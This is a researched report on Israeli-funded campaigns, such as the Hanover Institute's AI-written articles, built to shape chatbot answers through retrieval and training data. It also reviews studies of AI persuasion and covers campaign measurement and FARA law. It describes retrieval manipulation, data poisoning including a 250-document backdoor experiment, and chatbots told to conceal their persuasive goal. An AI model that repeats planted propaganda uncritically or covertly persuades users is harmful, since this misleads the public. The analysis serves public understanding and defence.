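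Israel probably paid much less for the institute than some reports suggest. The $900,000 mentioned by Responsible Statecraft is the price of Piro's "Digital Storytelling Pilot". The Jerusalem Post's *Israel-linked $1 million US media campaign targeting Americans, filings show* reports that the pilot's budget included $400,000 for producing videos and $100,000 for measurement. The second work order is a better match for the institute. It is a $100,000 "Fact Based Content Initiative" dated 20 July, less than three weeks before the site began publishing. Novara Media's *Israel Is Trying to Game ChatGPT Results About Gaza and the IDF* (2026) also gives $100,000 as the cost of the articles.

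For that money, Piro produced 124 reports with more than 560,000 words, by Porath's count. The institute published them between 6 and 14 August, 73 of them on just two days. The average report is about 4,500 words. If the whole $100,000 went on these reports, each cost a little over $800, and the cost per report has fallen with every one added since.

People could hardly have written so much so quickly without a large staff, and detection software also suggests that AI did most of the writing. 404 Media ran three of the articles through Pangram, which classified all three as entirely AI-written apart from their bibliographies. Responsible Statecraft tested 12 randomly chosen articles with GPTZero, which classified all 12 as AI-written, 11 with high confidence and one with moderate confidence. Such tools make mistakes, but the two sets of results are consistent with each other and with the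 pace of publication.

None of the reports has a named author. On its "about" page, the institute says this is meant to make readers judge the sources, and that its subject attracts harassment. It also says there that a relative who had survived Auschwitz inspired an unnamed "original founder".

Porath reports that the site originally claimed the institute operated without external funding. But Piro's filings describe the firm as distributing the material for Havas, which was working for LaPam. By 16 August, a small notice at the bottom of the site named Piro and the Israeli agency. Piro had been sending the Justice Department copies of the reports since at least 7 August, so within a day of the launch, anyone who knew where to look could have found out who was paying.

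### How the reports are written

Nearly every headline is a question that someone might type into a chatbot, such as whether Israel has a policy of starvation in Gaza. A page whose title closely matches the user's question is more likely to come up in the chatbot's search. The articles cite real sources, including the World Bank, UN agencies and human rights groups, though 404 Media found no links to them. Alice Lee, an analyst at NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, told Responsible Statecraft that language models favour concrete statistics and strong citations, both of which the articles have.

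Many of the statements in these reports are accurate, and the bias is mostly in what the reports emphasise. The Hanover Institute's *Is Israel Committing War Crimes in Gaza?* (2026) opens by stating that no court has entered a verdict, and counts "zero trials and zero convictions". But the lack of a conviction is weak evidence about whether anyone committed a crime, especially when there has been no trial. A report on starvation argues similarly that when a seventh organisation reaches the same conclusion as six others, it doesn't become a court's finding. That is true, but seven organisations that examined the evidence separately would still make a stronger case than one.

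The institute sometimes disagrees with the Israeli government. One of its reports calls foreign funding a weak explanation for antisemitic incidents at universities, although Netanyahu has promoted that theory. Such disagreements could make the site look more independent to readers, and perhaps to software that scores sources for reliability.

The Hanover Institute's *Do the Rothschilds Control the World's Banks?* (2026) compares ChatGPT's answers with Reddit's search results for the same 20 questions about an old antisemitic conspiracy theory. ChatGPT rejected the theory every time, while the Reddit results affirmed it by about seven to one. The institute's own results suggest that ChatGPT needed no correction, at least on this subject. They may also explain why Piro is interested in where chatbots find information. Its website offers to map and score everything "the models read", including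 Reddit threads and YouTube transcripts.

### What happened when journalists asked the chatbots

In April 2026 Parscale's team told Axios that popular AI systems were incorporating information from its sites, but declined to publish data. Market Brew's founder, Scott Stouffer, was more cautious. He called it a misconception that anyone can "influence or persuade AI systems directly", and said his company makes a client's information more likely to come up when someone asks a question. That describes retrieval fairly but understates its possible effect on answers. If a chatbot bases its answer on the pages it retrieves, changing which pages it retrieves can change the answer without influencing the model directly.

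Journalists have run several tests of their own. Politico's is known here through other outlets' summaries.

| Date in 2026 | Tester | Chatbots | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Washington Examiner | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude | Various prompts | No Clock Tower X site cited |
| April | Axios | ChatGPT | About Israel and Hamas, using wording from one of the sites | No Clock Tower X site cited |
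| July | Drop Site News | Perplexity, Copilot | Whether greater military cooperation with Israel benefits the US | Perplexity answered "Yes", with Allyvia as its top source; Copilot also cited the firm's sites |
| July | Drop Site News | Perplexity, Copilot, ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude | The latest news from Paxpoint.org | Perplexity and Copilot did not mention the Israeli connection; the other three did |
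| August | Politico, reported by Calcalist | ChatGPT, Perplexity | About Gaza, anti-Zionism and antisemitism | Both cited Hanover Institute articles |

The work may have begun to succeed in the summer, but the tests in the table differ too much to show that. Perplexity and Copilot, which cited Clock Tower X's sites in July, were not tested in March and April. ChatGPT was, but the articles it cited in August came from the Hanover Institute. So the table contains no example of a chatbot that ignored Clock Tower X's sites in the spring and cited them later.

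The choice of question also affects the results. Drop Site's question about military cooperation is almost exactly the subject of Allyvia, and probably few other pages address it so directly. The question about Paxpoint named the site, so any chatbot with web search would look it up. That made it a good test of whether chatbots warn users about a source, but not of whether they would find the source unprompted.

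Politico's test is the strongest evidence that the method can work on a subject that many other pages cover, as they do Gaza. Its questions were neutral, according to Politis' *Politico Probe Examines Israeli Effort to Shape AI Responses on Gaza*. The citations must have come from retrieval, because Politico published its findings by 17 August, at most eleven days after the institute began publishing. That is far too soon for a developer to have trained and released a model on the reports.

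Even so, a citation doesn't show that the cited page affected the chatbot's conclusion. Perplexity might have answered "Yes" without Allyvia, because many American officials and think tanks say the same. A chatbot can also cite a Hanover report for an uncontroversial fact, or as an example of the Israeli position. To measure the effect, a tester would ask each question many times, with the site available and with it blocked, and compare the answers. The repetition is needed because a chatbot may give different sources each time. Anthropic, which makes Claude, told the Washington Examiner that its search results can vary from one moment to the next.

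A single test also can't show how often users see these sites. Allyvia would have a substantial effect on Copilot's answers about military cooperation if it were cited in half of them, but hardly any if it were cited in one in a thousand. None of the reported results for the Israeli sites includes a citation rate.

### Have the models learned from the sites?

Responsible Statecraft goes further, writing that Drop Site's investigation found that Copilot, Gemini and other chatbots had been "successfully trained" on data from Clock Tower X's sites. Disinformation experts who reviewed Drop Site's analysis of chatbot answers and training data told the publication that the operation was working. But it is very hard for outsiders to prove that a commercial model learned from a particular site, because the largest developers do not publish their full training data, and a chatbot that can search the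 web may accurately describe a site it was never trained on. The Substack newsletter projectosint likewise points out that Politico's test showed that chatbots could retrieve Hanover's material, not that developers had trained models on it.

The best public evidence on training is The Guardian's finding that seven of the sites appeared 294 times in Common Crawl's July index. Any developer who uses the July collection therefore has access to whatever text the crawler saved from those sites. The finding doesn't show whether a developer kept the pages after filtering, whether they went into a finished model, or whether they changed the model's answers. The 294 entries are about one in seven million of the index's roughly two billion items, and some may be repeat copies or pages with little text. The July index is too early to include the Hanover Institute's reports.

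DFRLab and Drop Site both cite an October 2025 experiment in which researchers at Anthropic and two British institutes found that 250 planted documents were enough to corrupt models with up to 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Clock Tower X has passed the 250-document figure, but the comparison is misleading because the researchers planted a trigger phrase that made the models produce gibberish. Ordinary text did not use the phrase, so nothing else in the training data taught the models to respond to it differently. A page defending Israel's conduct in Gaza has to compete with a mass of other writing on that subject.

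DFRLab's study of Russian and Chinese propaganda is a closer comparison. Its main subject is the Pravda network, a collection of pro-Kremlin websites that has used AI tools to publish millions of items. In November 2024, Common Crawl contained 37 articles from the network's English-language site. A year later it contained about 40,000, more than 130 times the number of appearances by Clock Tower X's sites in July. DFRLab expects this to skew the answers of future models, but it could not yet test that because the model it used, Meta's large Llama 3.1 405B, has training data that ends in December 2023, before most of the Pravda material existed.

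The researchers could test older propaganda by giving the model the first sentence of an article and checking whether it continued with the rest. Their results varied widely:

| Material | Presence in Common Crawl | Could the model reproduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| One 2023 article by RT, the Russian state broadcaster, about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine | At least 17 copies | Almost word for word |
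| Reliable Russian News, a site in Russia's Doppelgänger operation | Nearly 10,000 pages | No |
| Ordinary pages from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public-relations firms | Many pages, but the ones checked had no article text | No |
| A Chinese state broadcaster's press release, distributed through Glassbridge | Readable text | Almost word for word |

The number of archived pages is a poor guide to what a model learns. DFRLab thinks the RT article got through partly because Common Crawl had copied it so often. Repetition of the claim elsewhere and the lack of non-Russian reporting about it could also give such material more influence than its quantity suggests. Nearly 10,000 pages from Reliable Russian News left no trace that the researchers could find, perhaps because Meta filtered them out. Glassbridge's pages appear only after a browser runs some code, which Common Crawl's crawler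 does not do, so the crawler could not capture their content.

However, a model might learn a claim from several sources and repeat it in its own words without having memorised any of them. The failure to reproduce Reliable Russian News articles word for word is therefore good evidence against memorisation, but weaker evidence that the site had no influence.

On this evidence, Clock Tower X's sites have probably had little effect through training so far, because they are few and recent, and models already have abundant material on the subject. The sites may have the best chance of influencing models on specific claims that hardly anyone else discusses, since less text would contradict them. Smaller developers are more exposed than the largest ones because they rely more on public archives and, according to DFRLab, are less likely to filter them rigorously.

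### Other sites that chatbots cite

Research on American elections suggests that retrieval is the more immediate weakness. One man, Ben Torres Ezrick, used AI to build the Ballot Brief, a website meant to influence chatbots' answers about the 2026 midterms. The Washington Post found that ChatGPT cited it in 22% of answers to questions about the election and Copilot in 75% (Werdmuller, 2026, *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*). Claude at first tended to cite established voter guides from nonprofit organisations, but in the second round of tests it often linked to the Ballot Brief. Test results can therefore go out of date quickly, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on the failed tests of March and April.

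NewsGuard found a similar problem with partisan websites that look like local newspapers. In its audit of seven chatbots, 48.2% of 168 answers cited at least one such site, and only one answer identified a site as partisan, according to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026). NewsGuard sells reliability labels for news sources, so it benefits from attention to the problem. But its figures show how often chatbots cited these sites across a fixed set of answers, which is more informative than the single examples available for the Israeli sites.

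Many of these citations probably occur because few other pages answer the question. Local newspapers may have published little about a House race or a ballot measure, so a site that covers every contest can easily become the best available match, even if the chatbot has no bias toward partisan material.

Commercial publishers exploit the same weakness. Minuttia and Convex Works' *Self-Promotional Content Data Study* examined answers to 18,084 questions about software, on Google and several chatbots. Between 34% and 47% of the product lists cited in those answers promoted the publisher's own product. Of those promotional lists, 87% ranked that product first and only 16% clearly disclosed the connection. The share of promotional lists ranged from 12% to 76% depending on the type of software, perhaps because some types have fewer independent reviews. Both companies work in marketing, and software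 recommendations differ from answers about a war, but the study shows that chatbots regularly use sources with an obvious interest in the answer.

Israel's contractors face more competition than most of these publishers on the central questions about Gaza, and less on narrower ones. Allyvia and Econora cover narrower subjects, such as defence cooperation and trade, so they may be more useful to the client than their dull material suggests. Answers on those subjects may not change anyone's view of the war, but they could support the argument that the alliance is good for Americans. About 42% of American adults now ask AI questions, according to a Pew figure quoted by Werdmuller, so even a site with a few hundred human visitors a month could reach many people through chatbot answers.

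### How AI companies have responded

The AI companies have said little about the Israeli projects. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which collects allegations about companies and asks them to respond, contacted OpenAI about Clock Tower X in October 2025. In spring 2026, OpenAI did not answer the Washington Examiner's questions, and Google declined to comment. Anthropic told the Examiner that it regularly reviews cases in which Claude gives users low-quality sources and tries to reduce them.

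Differences between chatbots show that companies can limit the influence of such websites. NPR investigated websites of unknown origin that posed as local news and supported Democratic candidates for the House. ChatGPT used them in its answers, but Google's products avoided promoting them (Huo, 2026, *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*). Both companies had access to the same material, so the difference probably lies in how they select or rank pages. In Drop Site's test, three of the five chatbots told the user about Paxpoint's connection to Israel, which was disclosed in a notice at the bottom of the site. Such a warning leaves the information available and lets the user decide how far to trust it.

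OpenAI has acted more firmly against people who use its own service to produce propaganda. Fortune (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI banned a group of Russian ChatGPT accounts that were promoting an organisation called the Burke Institute. OpenAI found that most of the posts had few views, although some of the Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers. As in the Hanover Institute case, the campaign used the name of an institute and AI-written material. Banning the accounts doesn't remove finished articles from the web, where any chatbot can still retrieve them, and the writers can switch to another company's model.

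Blocking the websites from retrieval would deal with them more directly, and a company could do it in minutes using the list in Clock Tower X's public filings. The company would also have to decide whether to treat Israeli government material differently from other governments' material, and whether to block sites that openly name their sponsor. Blocked sites could also be replaced cheaply. In September 2026, a month after the first reports on the Hanover Institute, *Israel Is Funding AI Chatbot Propaganda* (Thakker, 2026) described another Israeli-funded website that appeared to be designed for chatbots.

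## Can such a campaign change opinions, and could the pilot show it?

A campaign like Starboard's can probably change a small number of opinions. Experiments with political advertising tend to find effects of about one percentage point. Recent studies of AI persuasion have found much larger effects, but mostly in long conversations, which Starboard's reported terms do not include. Starboard could detect a one-point change in the pilot only if it withheld its content from a randomly chosen group and polled a very large number of people.

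### Persuasion by AI in conversation

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI models with human persuaders, with 6,923 participants and almost 19,000 conversations. In three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a person who argued for it, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The table shows how far participants' ratings moved compared with the control group's.

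| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Canvassers from a fundraising firm | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI seems to have won by supplying more information. Its replies averaged 294 words and came almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited an AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

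The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more than the control group, while canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased donations by only about 7 pence.

Most of the change in opinion didn't last. In September 2026 the researchers polled 2,782 of the participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

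Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to everyday use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to spend eight weeks with either an ordinary chatbot or one that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. At the end, some of the people with the ordinary chatbot also had one conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them. The covert arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the open conversation moved it by 21.

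Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger, because a chatbot can't force its users into a debate. Their result is discouraging for Clock Tower X's websites, since a chatbot that cites one of them when someone happens to ask about Israel is more like the covert chatbot than the open debate. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) also found that models told to argue for a side clearly shifted people's opinions, while models that answered normally had no detectable effect.

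SparkFire's text messages do start a conversation about Israel, and a few recipients, such as Jessica in Alabama, kept it going for days. But the participants in these experiments had agreed to take part, whereas most people who get a political text from a stranger never reply. If the large effects carry over at all, they apply only to the small share who do reply.

### Advertising and other one-way messages

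Starboard's reported task is to distribute content, so advertising is a closer comparison. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* cites earlier experiments in which campaign ads raised a candidate's favourability by an average of 0.049 points on a five-point scale. The ads moved vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

A study in Nature, summarised in AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, gives a similar figure for ads. More than 2,000 Americans talked to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. After about six minutes, the pro-Harris chatbot had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That was roughly four times the average effect of ads tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections, so the average ad moved voters about one point. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion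 Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven newer models with standard campaign ads in experiments on 19,145 people. The models were more persuasive than the ads, with Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least.

One-way messages can have larger effects when people read them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that a conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion 2.94 points, or 41%, more than a fixed message written by the same model, which implies that the fixed message moved opinion by about 7 points. But the participants were taking a survey, and they read the message with far more attention than someone gives a video they scroll past in a newsletter. They also gave their opinions soon after reading it. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

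Argyle (2025) found that tailoring AI-written messages to the individual had little advantage over one generic message, so Starboard's data may do little to make its messages more persuasive. Interaction with the AI also added little, which conflicts with the 41% advantage above, and researchers have not settled how much conversation contributes. Starboard's lists may still be useful for deciding whom to contact.

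A Foreign Ministry official told Time magazine that one purpose of Clock Tower X's work was to keep young conservatives from drifting away from Israel, which means strengthening an opinion they already hold. According to *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, conversations with an AI made people less confident in their views on housing, immigration and economic policy for up to 21 days, but did not make anyone more confident. If the same is true of Israel, it may be easier to raise doubts among critics than to firm up wavering supporters. If Starboard asks people only whether they have a favourable view, its poll would miss both kinds of change.

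### How closely the experiments resemble the pilot

| Experiment | What it has in common with the pilot | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Polls the same people before and after, and months later | Long two-way conversations with willing participants |
| Velez and colleagues | Lasts for weeks and takes place in ordinary life | A chatbot on an economic policy, not distributed content |
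| Campaign ads from 2016 and 2020 | One-way political content | Candidates that Americans already knew well, and usually a single viewing |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion* | Includes fixed messages and a follow-up after a month | Participants read the message as part of a survey |

None of these closely matches Starboard's campaign. Starboard can show people several pieces of content over up to four months, which could have a larger effect than a single ad, or could bore them. Many Americans also have strong feelings about Israel and see news of its wars from other sources, so their opinions are probably harder to change than opinions on an obscure economic policy.

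To be persuaded by a message, a person has to receive it and then accept it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) account for both steps in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, which compares the cost of chatbots with that of ordinary campaigning. If an email changes the minds of 5% of those who read it, but only a fifth of recipients read it, it changes the minds of 1% of recipients.

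Researchers on both sides of the debate worry about the difference between the laboratory and real campaigns. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, accepts that the models are persuasive but doubts that this will easily become real influence. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if the technology worked as well outside studies as inside them, there should be signs by now, and finds none. That argument would be stronger if campaigns routinely ran controlled tests and published the results, because an effect of one or two points would be almost invisible without such tests.

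Israel's free trips for influencers seem to have had larger effects, at least on the guests. Lance Johnston, a conservative on Israel365's 2025 trip, said he had been "pretty anti–Israel" beforehand and was now fine with sending weapons, the Quincy Institute reports. But he had chosen to go, he met soldiers and officials in person, and there was no comparison group of similar influencers who stayed at home. His account also isn't evidence that his followers changed their minds.

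### What a sound pilot needs

The polls in Starboard's reported terms could show that opinion moved, but not why, because the terms don't mention a control group.

The remedy is random assignment. Starboard would choose its audience first, then have a computer randomly choose which members receive the content. If both groups are large, they will be alike on average in age, religion, news habits and feelings about Israel, including in ways nobody has thought to measure. War and politics then affect both groups equally, so if their opinions later differ by more than chance would explain, the content caused the difference.

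Starboard should find it fairly easy to keep a control group because it controls the list. It can email half of the people it selects and exclude the other half from both the emails and the lists it uploads to advertising platforms. Public content is harder to withhold. If Starboard also posts the videos on YouTube, people in the control group may see them there, which would make the measured difference between the groups smaller than the real effect.

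The comparison has to include everyone Starboard tried to reach, not just those who opened the messages, because people who choose to watch a pro-Israel video were probably friendlier to Israel to begin with. A good alternative is to send the control group something unrelated, such as a video on energy prices, and compare the people who opened each message. The subject lines have to be equally inviting and must not reveal the topic, or different kinds of people will open them. Hackenburg and colleagues did something similar by giving their control group a non-political chat.

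Polling the same people before and after shows who changed their mind. It also makes the result more precise, because most of the variation in opinion comes from disagreements that existed before the campaign. A later poll shows how much of the change lasts. If a campaign's effect faded as fast as the AI's did in the British experiments, only about a seventh of it would be left after several months. Starboard could stop sending content on day 90 and use the last 30 days of the contract to measure how much remains. Another poll in the summer would be even more useful, since Israel wants these people's support for years.

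Finally, Starboard and LDRS should write down what counts as a conversion before they see any results. Researchers call this preregistration when they file the plan publicly. The definition matters because the same results can yield several accurate figures, and a firm selling persuasion would rather quote the most impressive one. In the British experiments, for example, 48% of people who initially opposed their assigned policy supported it after talking to the AI, while the average effect on everyone was about 14 points on the scale.

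Deciding in advance also prevents a search for lucky results. If Starboard asked five questions about Israel and looked at the answers in four age groups, it would have 20 comparisons. Even if the campaign changed no opinions, on average one of the 20 would pass the usual 5% test for a real effect.

People may also change their opinions without acting differently. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured both what people thought and what they did after talking to an AI. Hackenburg and colleagues summarise such work as showing that effects on attitudes and behaviour can be unrelated, and that the fact-heavy conversations that best change attitudes do less to produce political action. So if Israel ultimately wants people to vote or call their representatives, the pilot should measure those actions separately.

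### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose Starboard spends the full $500,000, reaches 500,000 people, and raises support for Israel among them by one percentage point. It would have gained 5,000 supporters at $100 each.

If the news also moves support during the campaign, a control group would show that effect, but a simple comparison of polls before and after would not separate it from the campaign's effect.

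| Effect of the news | Change between the two polls | Supporters the campaign seems to gain | Apparent cost each | Real cost each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1 point | 5,000 | $100 | $100 |
| +2 points | +3 points | 15,000 | About $33 | $100 |
| −2 points | −1 point | None; a loss of 5,000 | Cannot be calculated | $100 |

The same campaign can therefore look like a bargain or a failure. Support for Israel has been falling, so the last row is at least as realistic as the one above it. That gives Starboard its own commercial reason to want a control group.

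If only 14% of the effect lasted for several months, as with the AI conversations, 700 of the 5,000 new supporters would remain, and each would have cost about $714.

The groups also have to be large enough. The next table gives the number of people needed if about half of the audience supports Israel at the start. It assumes the usual 80% chance of detecting a real effect of a given size and 5% chance of reporting an effect when there is none.

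| Real effect | People who must answer in each group |
|---|---|
| 5 points | About 1,600 |
| 2 points | About 9,800 |
| 1 point | About 39,000 |
| Half a point | About 157,000 |

Halving the effect quadruples the required sample, so it matters how many people see the content. If Starboard's videos raise support by one point among viewers, but only half of the treated group watches them, the difference between the groups is half a point and the test needs 157,000 people in each group.

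Asking the same people twice reduces these numbers. If someone's first answer predicts the second well, with a correlation of 0.8, detecting a one-point effect takes about 14,000 people in each group instead of 39,000. Comparing email, advertisements and text messages would take more people, because each would need its own group.

A $500,000 project could not normally afford to poll 78,000 people. At a hypothetical price of $3 per answer, polling them twice would cost $468,000. But Starboard can email surveys to its own list for very little money. If 2% of recipients answered, it would have to email 3.9 million people from its database of 25 million. People who answer political surveys by email are not typical of the list, so the result would mainly apply to people like them.

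Even a test of that size would give only a rough estimate of the cost per conversion. With 39,000 people in each group and a measured effect of one point, the real effect could plausibly be between 0.3 and 1.7 points, so each conversion could have cost from $59 to about $335. With 1,000 people in each group, a more typical poll size, the range would run from a loss of 3.4 points to a gain of 5.4, so LDRS would not know whether the campaign had helped.

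If Starboard gives LDRS its cost per converted voice without a range, it will be hiding most of what the client needs to know.

### How the polls could still mislead

A control group accounts for the effect of news, but other problems, such as dropout, can remain. Suppose 1,000 people answer the first poll and half of them support Israel. The content changes nobody's mind but annoys 100 of the opponents into unsubscribing. In the second poll, 500 of the remaining 900 people support Israel, or almost 56%, so Starboard appears to have raised support by nearly six points. The untreated group would not show this gain, because no content drove its opponents away, so comparing the two groups would also give the wrong result.

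Hackenburg and colleagues checked for this when they polled people again. Participants who had talked to an AI were as likely to return as those who had talked to a person, and the AI's lead remained after the researchers adjusted for dropouts. Starboard could also check for this by reporting how many people left each group and their initial opinions.

Respondents may also work out who is behind the survey. Contractors' content can carry a notice naming Israel, as did an email that Clock Tower X (2026) sent in April under the name "The Truth about Iran". If the same sender polls people about Israel a few days later, they will probably connect the two. Some will give the answer they think the sender wants, and others will give a hostile one out of irritation. The control group has less reason to do either, because it has not seen the notice.

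A separate polling company would also help here, especially if it put the questions in a longer survey on several subjects. So would a delayed poll. The British researchers point out that people who merely wanted to please them would be unlikely to still be doing so five to ten months later.

Sentiment scores, which cover only people who comment, are even easier to misread. Suppose critics fill the comments under Starboard's first videos, then lose interest and stop commenting. The share of friendly comments rises, though nobody's opinion has changed. The share also rises if a platform starts showing the videos to people who like them. There is also no control group of commenters.

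### What Israel got for its earlier spending

Israel has already spent far more on other contractors than on Starboard, but there is no published controlled test of their work. The main account of the results is a July 2026 Time magazine investigation, which consists mostly of what officials and participants said.

The investigation concerned Clock Tower X. Its contract called for 100 original pieces of content a month and tens of millions of monthly impressions, according to Ynetnews' *Israel hired Trump’s former digital guru to sway MAGA over Iran deal* (2026). Three people familiar with the campaign told Time that conservative influencers received suggested wording through private group chats. Their pay depended on the impressions and engagement their posts generated, according to a passage quoted by Common Dreams. This is a poor incentive for persuasion, since an angry reply also counts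 as engagement. One of the influencers, Eyal Yakoby, said he was paid to fight antisemitism and never to promote a view he didn't hold.

Raw Story's *Rattled White House fears ex-aide took millions for op* (2026) quotes a passage in which an Israeli official complained that Brad Parscale "was supposed to make things better" but that things had "only gotten worse". Itamar Eichner (2026), writing in Hebrew for the Israeli news site Ynet, called the campaign a failure that had achieved the opposite of its aim. The Quincy Institute calls Israel's new methods "insufficient" so far to counter the loss of support, but warns against underestimating them.

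The campaign may have had an effect even though support fell in the polls, because support might have fallen further without it. No national poll could detect a modest success. If Clock Tower X had reached five million Americans and raised support among them by one percentage point, it would have gained 50,000 supporters, or about 0.02% of American adults. A single week of bad news from Gaza or Iran could outweigh such a gain many times over.

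The polls make a large success unlikely. Parscale's firm was to work mainly on young conservatives, and Pew found that Republicans under 50 became more hostile to Israel during the months the firm was active. If the campaign had moved most of them five or ten points toward Israel, something else would have had to move them even further the other way. That is possible in a year with a war against Iran, but a simpler explanation is that the campaign had no large effect.

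The official's complaint is therefore fair as a judgment on value for money, since Israel had hoped to reverse the trend, but it is weak evidence about the campaign's effect on the people who saw it. Withholding the campaign from a small comparison group from the start would have given Parscale and his client better evidence of that effect, at little extra cost in a contract worth $1.5 million a month.

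### Backlash after disclosure

There is better evidence of damage to Israel's relations with the Trump administration. On 17 June the United States and Iran reached a temporary ceasefire deal. Ynetnews reports that a senior American official soon noticed that several pro-Trump influencers had posted almost identical attacks on the deal, and concluded that someone was coordinating them. A senior intelligence official told Time that Americans paid by a foreign country were trying to change the views of the president or those around him.

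According to the Washington Examiner's *Brad Parscale pushes back on Vance’s claim of Israeli influence campaign*, Vice President JD Vance made his accusation about the Iran talks on Joe Rogan's podcast. He described a "very discreet, extremely well-funded campaign" and said its paid influencers had attacked him personally. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, then used the report to argue that Americans should worry about Israeli interference.

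Parscale denied all of it, telling Time that he had "never funded, organized, or participated" in any effort to undermine Trump, and blamed anonymous officials for inventing a conflict. The evidence for coordination is the similarity of the posts and one official's reading of them. Influencers who share a group chat could post similar messages without instructions from Israel, and plenty of conservatives disliked the deal for their own reasons. But whether or not the suspicion was correct, people in Washington were angry. Israel had hired Parscale partly because he seemed close to Trump, and the campaign harmed that relationship.

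It is less clear how people react when they learn who is behind a message. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), 1,800 people in the United States and Britain considered imaginary approaches from a political campaign. They judged an approach more harshly if it was meant to persuade them, and also if it came from an AI, both of which were true of SparkFire's texts.

Two recent experiments reached different results on whether such a reaction stops people from being persuaded. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) had 1,500 people discuss British policies with a chatbot that was working for a campaign. The chatbot had less effect on those who first saw its actual instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to conceal its goal. *Just the Facts* (2026) told people that an AI would try to talk them out of a conspiracy theory.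 Their belief still fell by 9.1 points on average, and the warning made no detectable difference.

The experiments differ in subject, but the kind of warning may better explain their different results. Most people assume any political message is meant to change their minds, so an announcement saying so is fairly harmless. Being shown that the speaker had orders to hide its purpose is more like catching it in a lie. If this explanation is right, a plain notice on Starboard's content may do little to weaken its effect, while people who discover after a long exchange that "Emma" works for Israel may feel deceived and become more hostile than before.

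Neither experiment used a foreign government as the sponsor, and that could be what Americans mind most. Starboard could find out by adding a question about trust to its polls. Those polls could not measure the harm to Israel in July, which came from a vice president who was never part of the audience.

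## What does US law require, and has it been followed?

An American firm can lawfully take a foreign government's money to change American opinion if it discloses the arrangement. The Foreign Agents Registration Act does not restrict what the firm argues, as the Department of Justice confirms in its guidance. Starboard has registered, so it has met the most basic requirement, but it is unclear whether it registered on time or will label what it sends. The grounds for complaint are stronger against other contractors, mainly over unlabelled text messages and unregistered influencers.

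### What a foreign agent has to do

Under the U.S. Code, anyone who becomes a foreign agent must file a registration statement within ten days. The agent must explain how far a foreign government supervises, owns or finances its client, so Starboard must describe Israel's relationship with LDRS. The agent must also list its employees and their work, what it spent on the project in the previous 60 days, and any election contributions it made in that time.

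Each person at the firm who works to further the foreign client's interests, apart from clerical staff, must also file a short form.

Starboard may have to disclose more before its first six-monthly statement in May. It must report changes to its agreement within ten days, so an extension of the pilot should become public quickly. If it ends its registration, it has 30 days from finishing work for the client to file a final statement of what it did and was paid. That statement would be due by about 12 March if the work ends with the pilot on 10 February.

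Registrants must also keep the names and addresses of the people they send material to, and preserve these records for three years after the registration ends. Justice Department and FBI officials can inspect the records, but they aren't included in the public database.

None of the main exemptions from registration seems to fit Starboard. The commercial exemption covers private, nonpolitical business and does not apply when a foreign government directs the work. Firms registered as lobbyists under a separate law can be exempt, but not if a foreign government is the main beneficiary. Religious, academic, scientific and artistic work loses its exemption once it becomes political. Another exemption covers countries whose defence the president considers vital to that of the United States, but no country currently has that status. Diplomats are exempt while doing official work, so an Israeli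 diplomat in Washington could probably publish Starboard's videos without registering.

### Starboard's registration date

Starboard signed its agreement on 13 October and filed on 28 October, according to Shaw. The Justice Department counts the ten days from the day a firm agrees to act as an agent. Starboard's deadline was 23 October if counted from the signature, so it filed five days late on that count.

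These dates alone don't prove a breach. The agreement may have taken effect after the parties signed it. Starboard may also have submitted its forms on time but paid the $305 fee later, and the department does not treat a registration as filed until it receives the fee.

Whether Starboard started work before it registered matters more. Under the department's guidance, a firm may not act as an agent until it has registered, even within the ten days. There is no public evidence that Starboard started early.

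SKDK, another firm in this group, took much longer, registering on 29 August under a contract that dates from April 2025. The department can treat a late filing as a deficiency and stop the firm from acting as an agent until it complies. Filing late is a crime only if the firm does so wilfully.

### What label would Starboard's content need?

The labelling rule, in the U.S. Code's *Filing and labeling of political propaganda* (2023), requires an agent to place a "conspicuous statement" in "informational materials" and file copies with the Justice Department within 48 hours of starting to send them. The heading still says "political propaganda", which Congress replaced in the rule itself with the more neutral "informational materials" in 1995.

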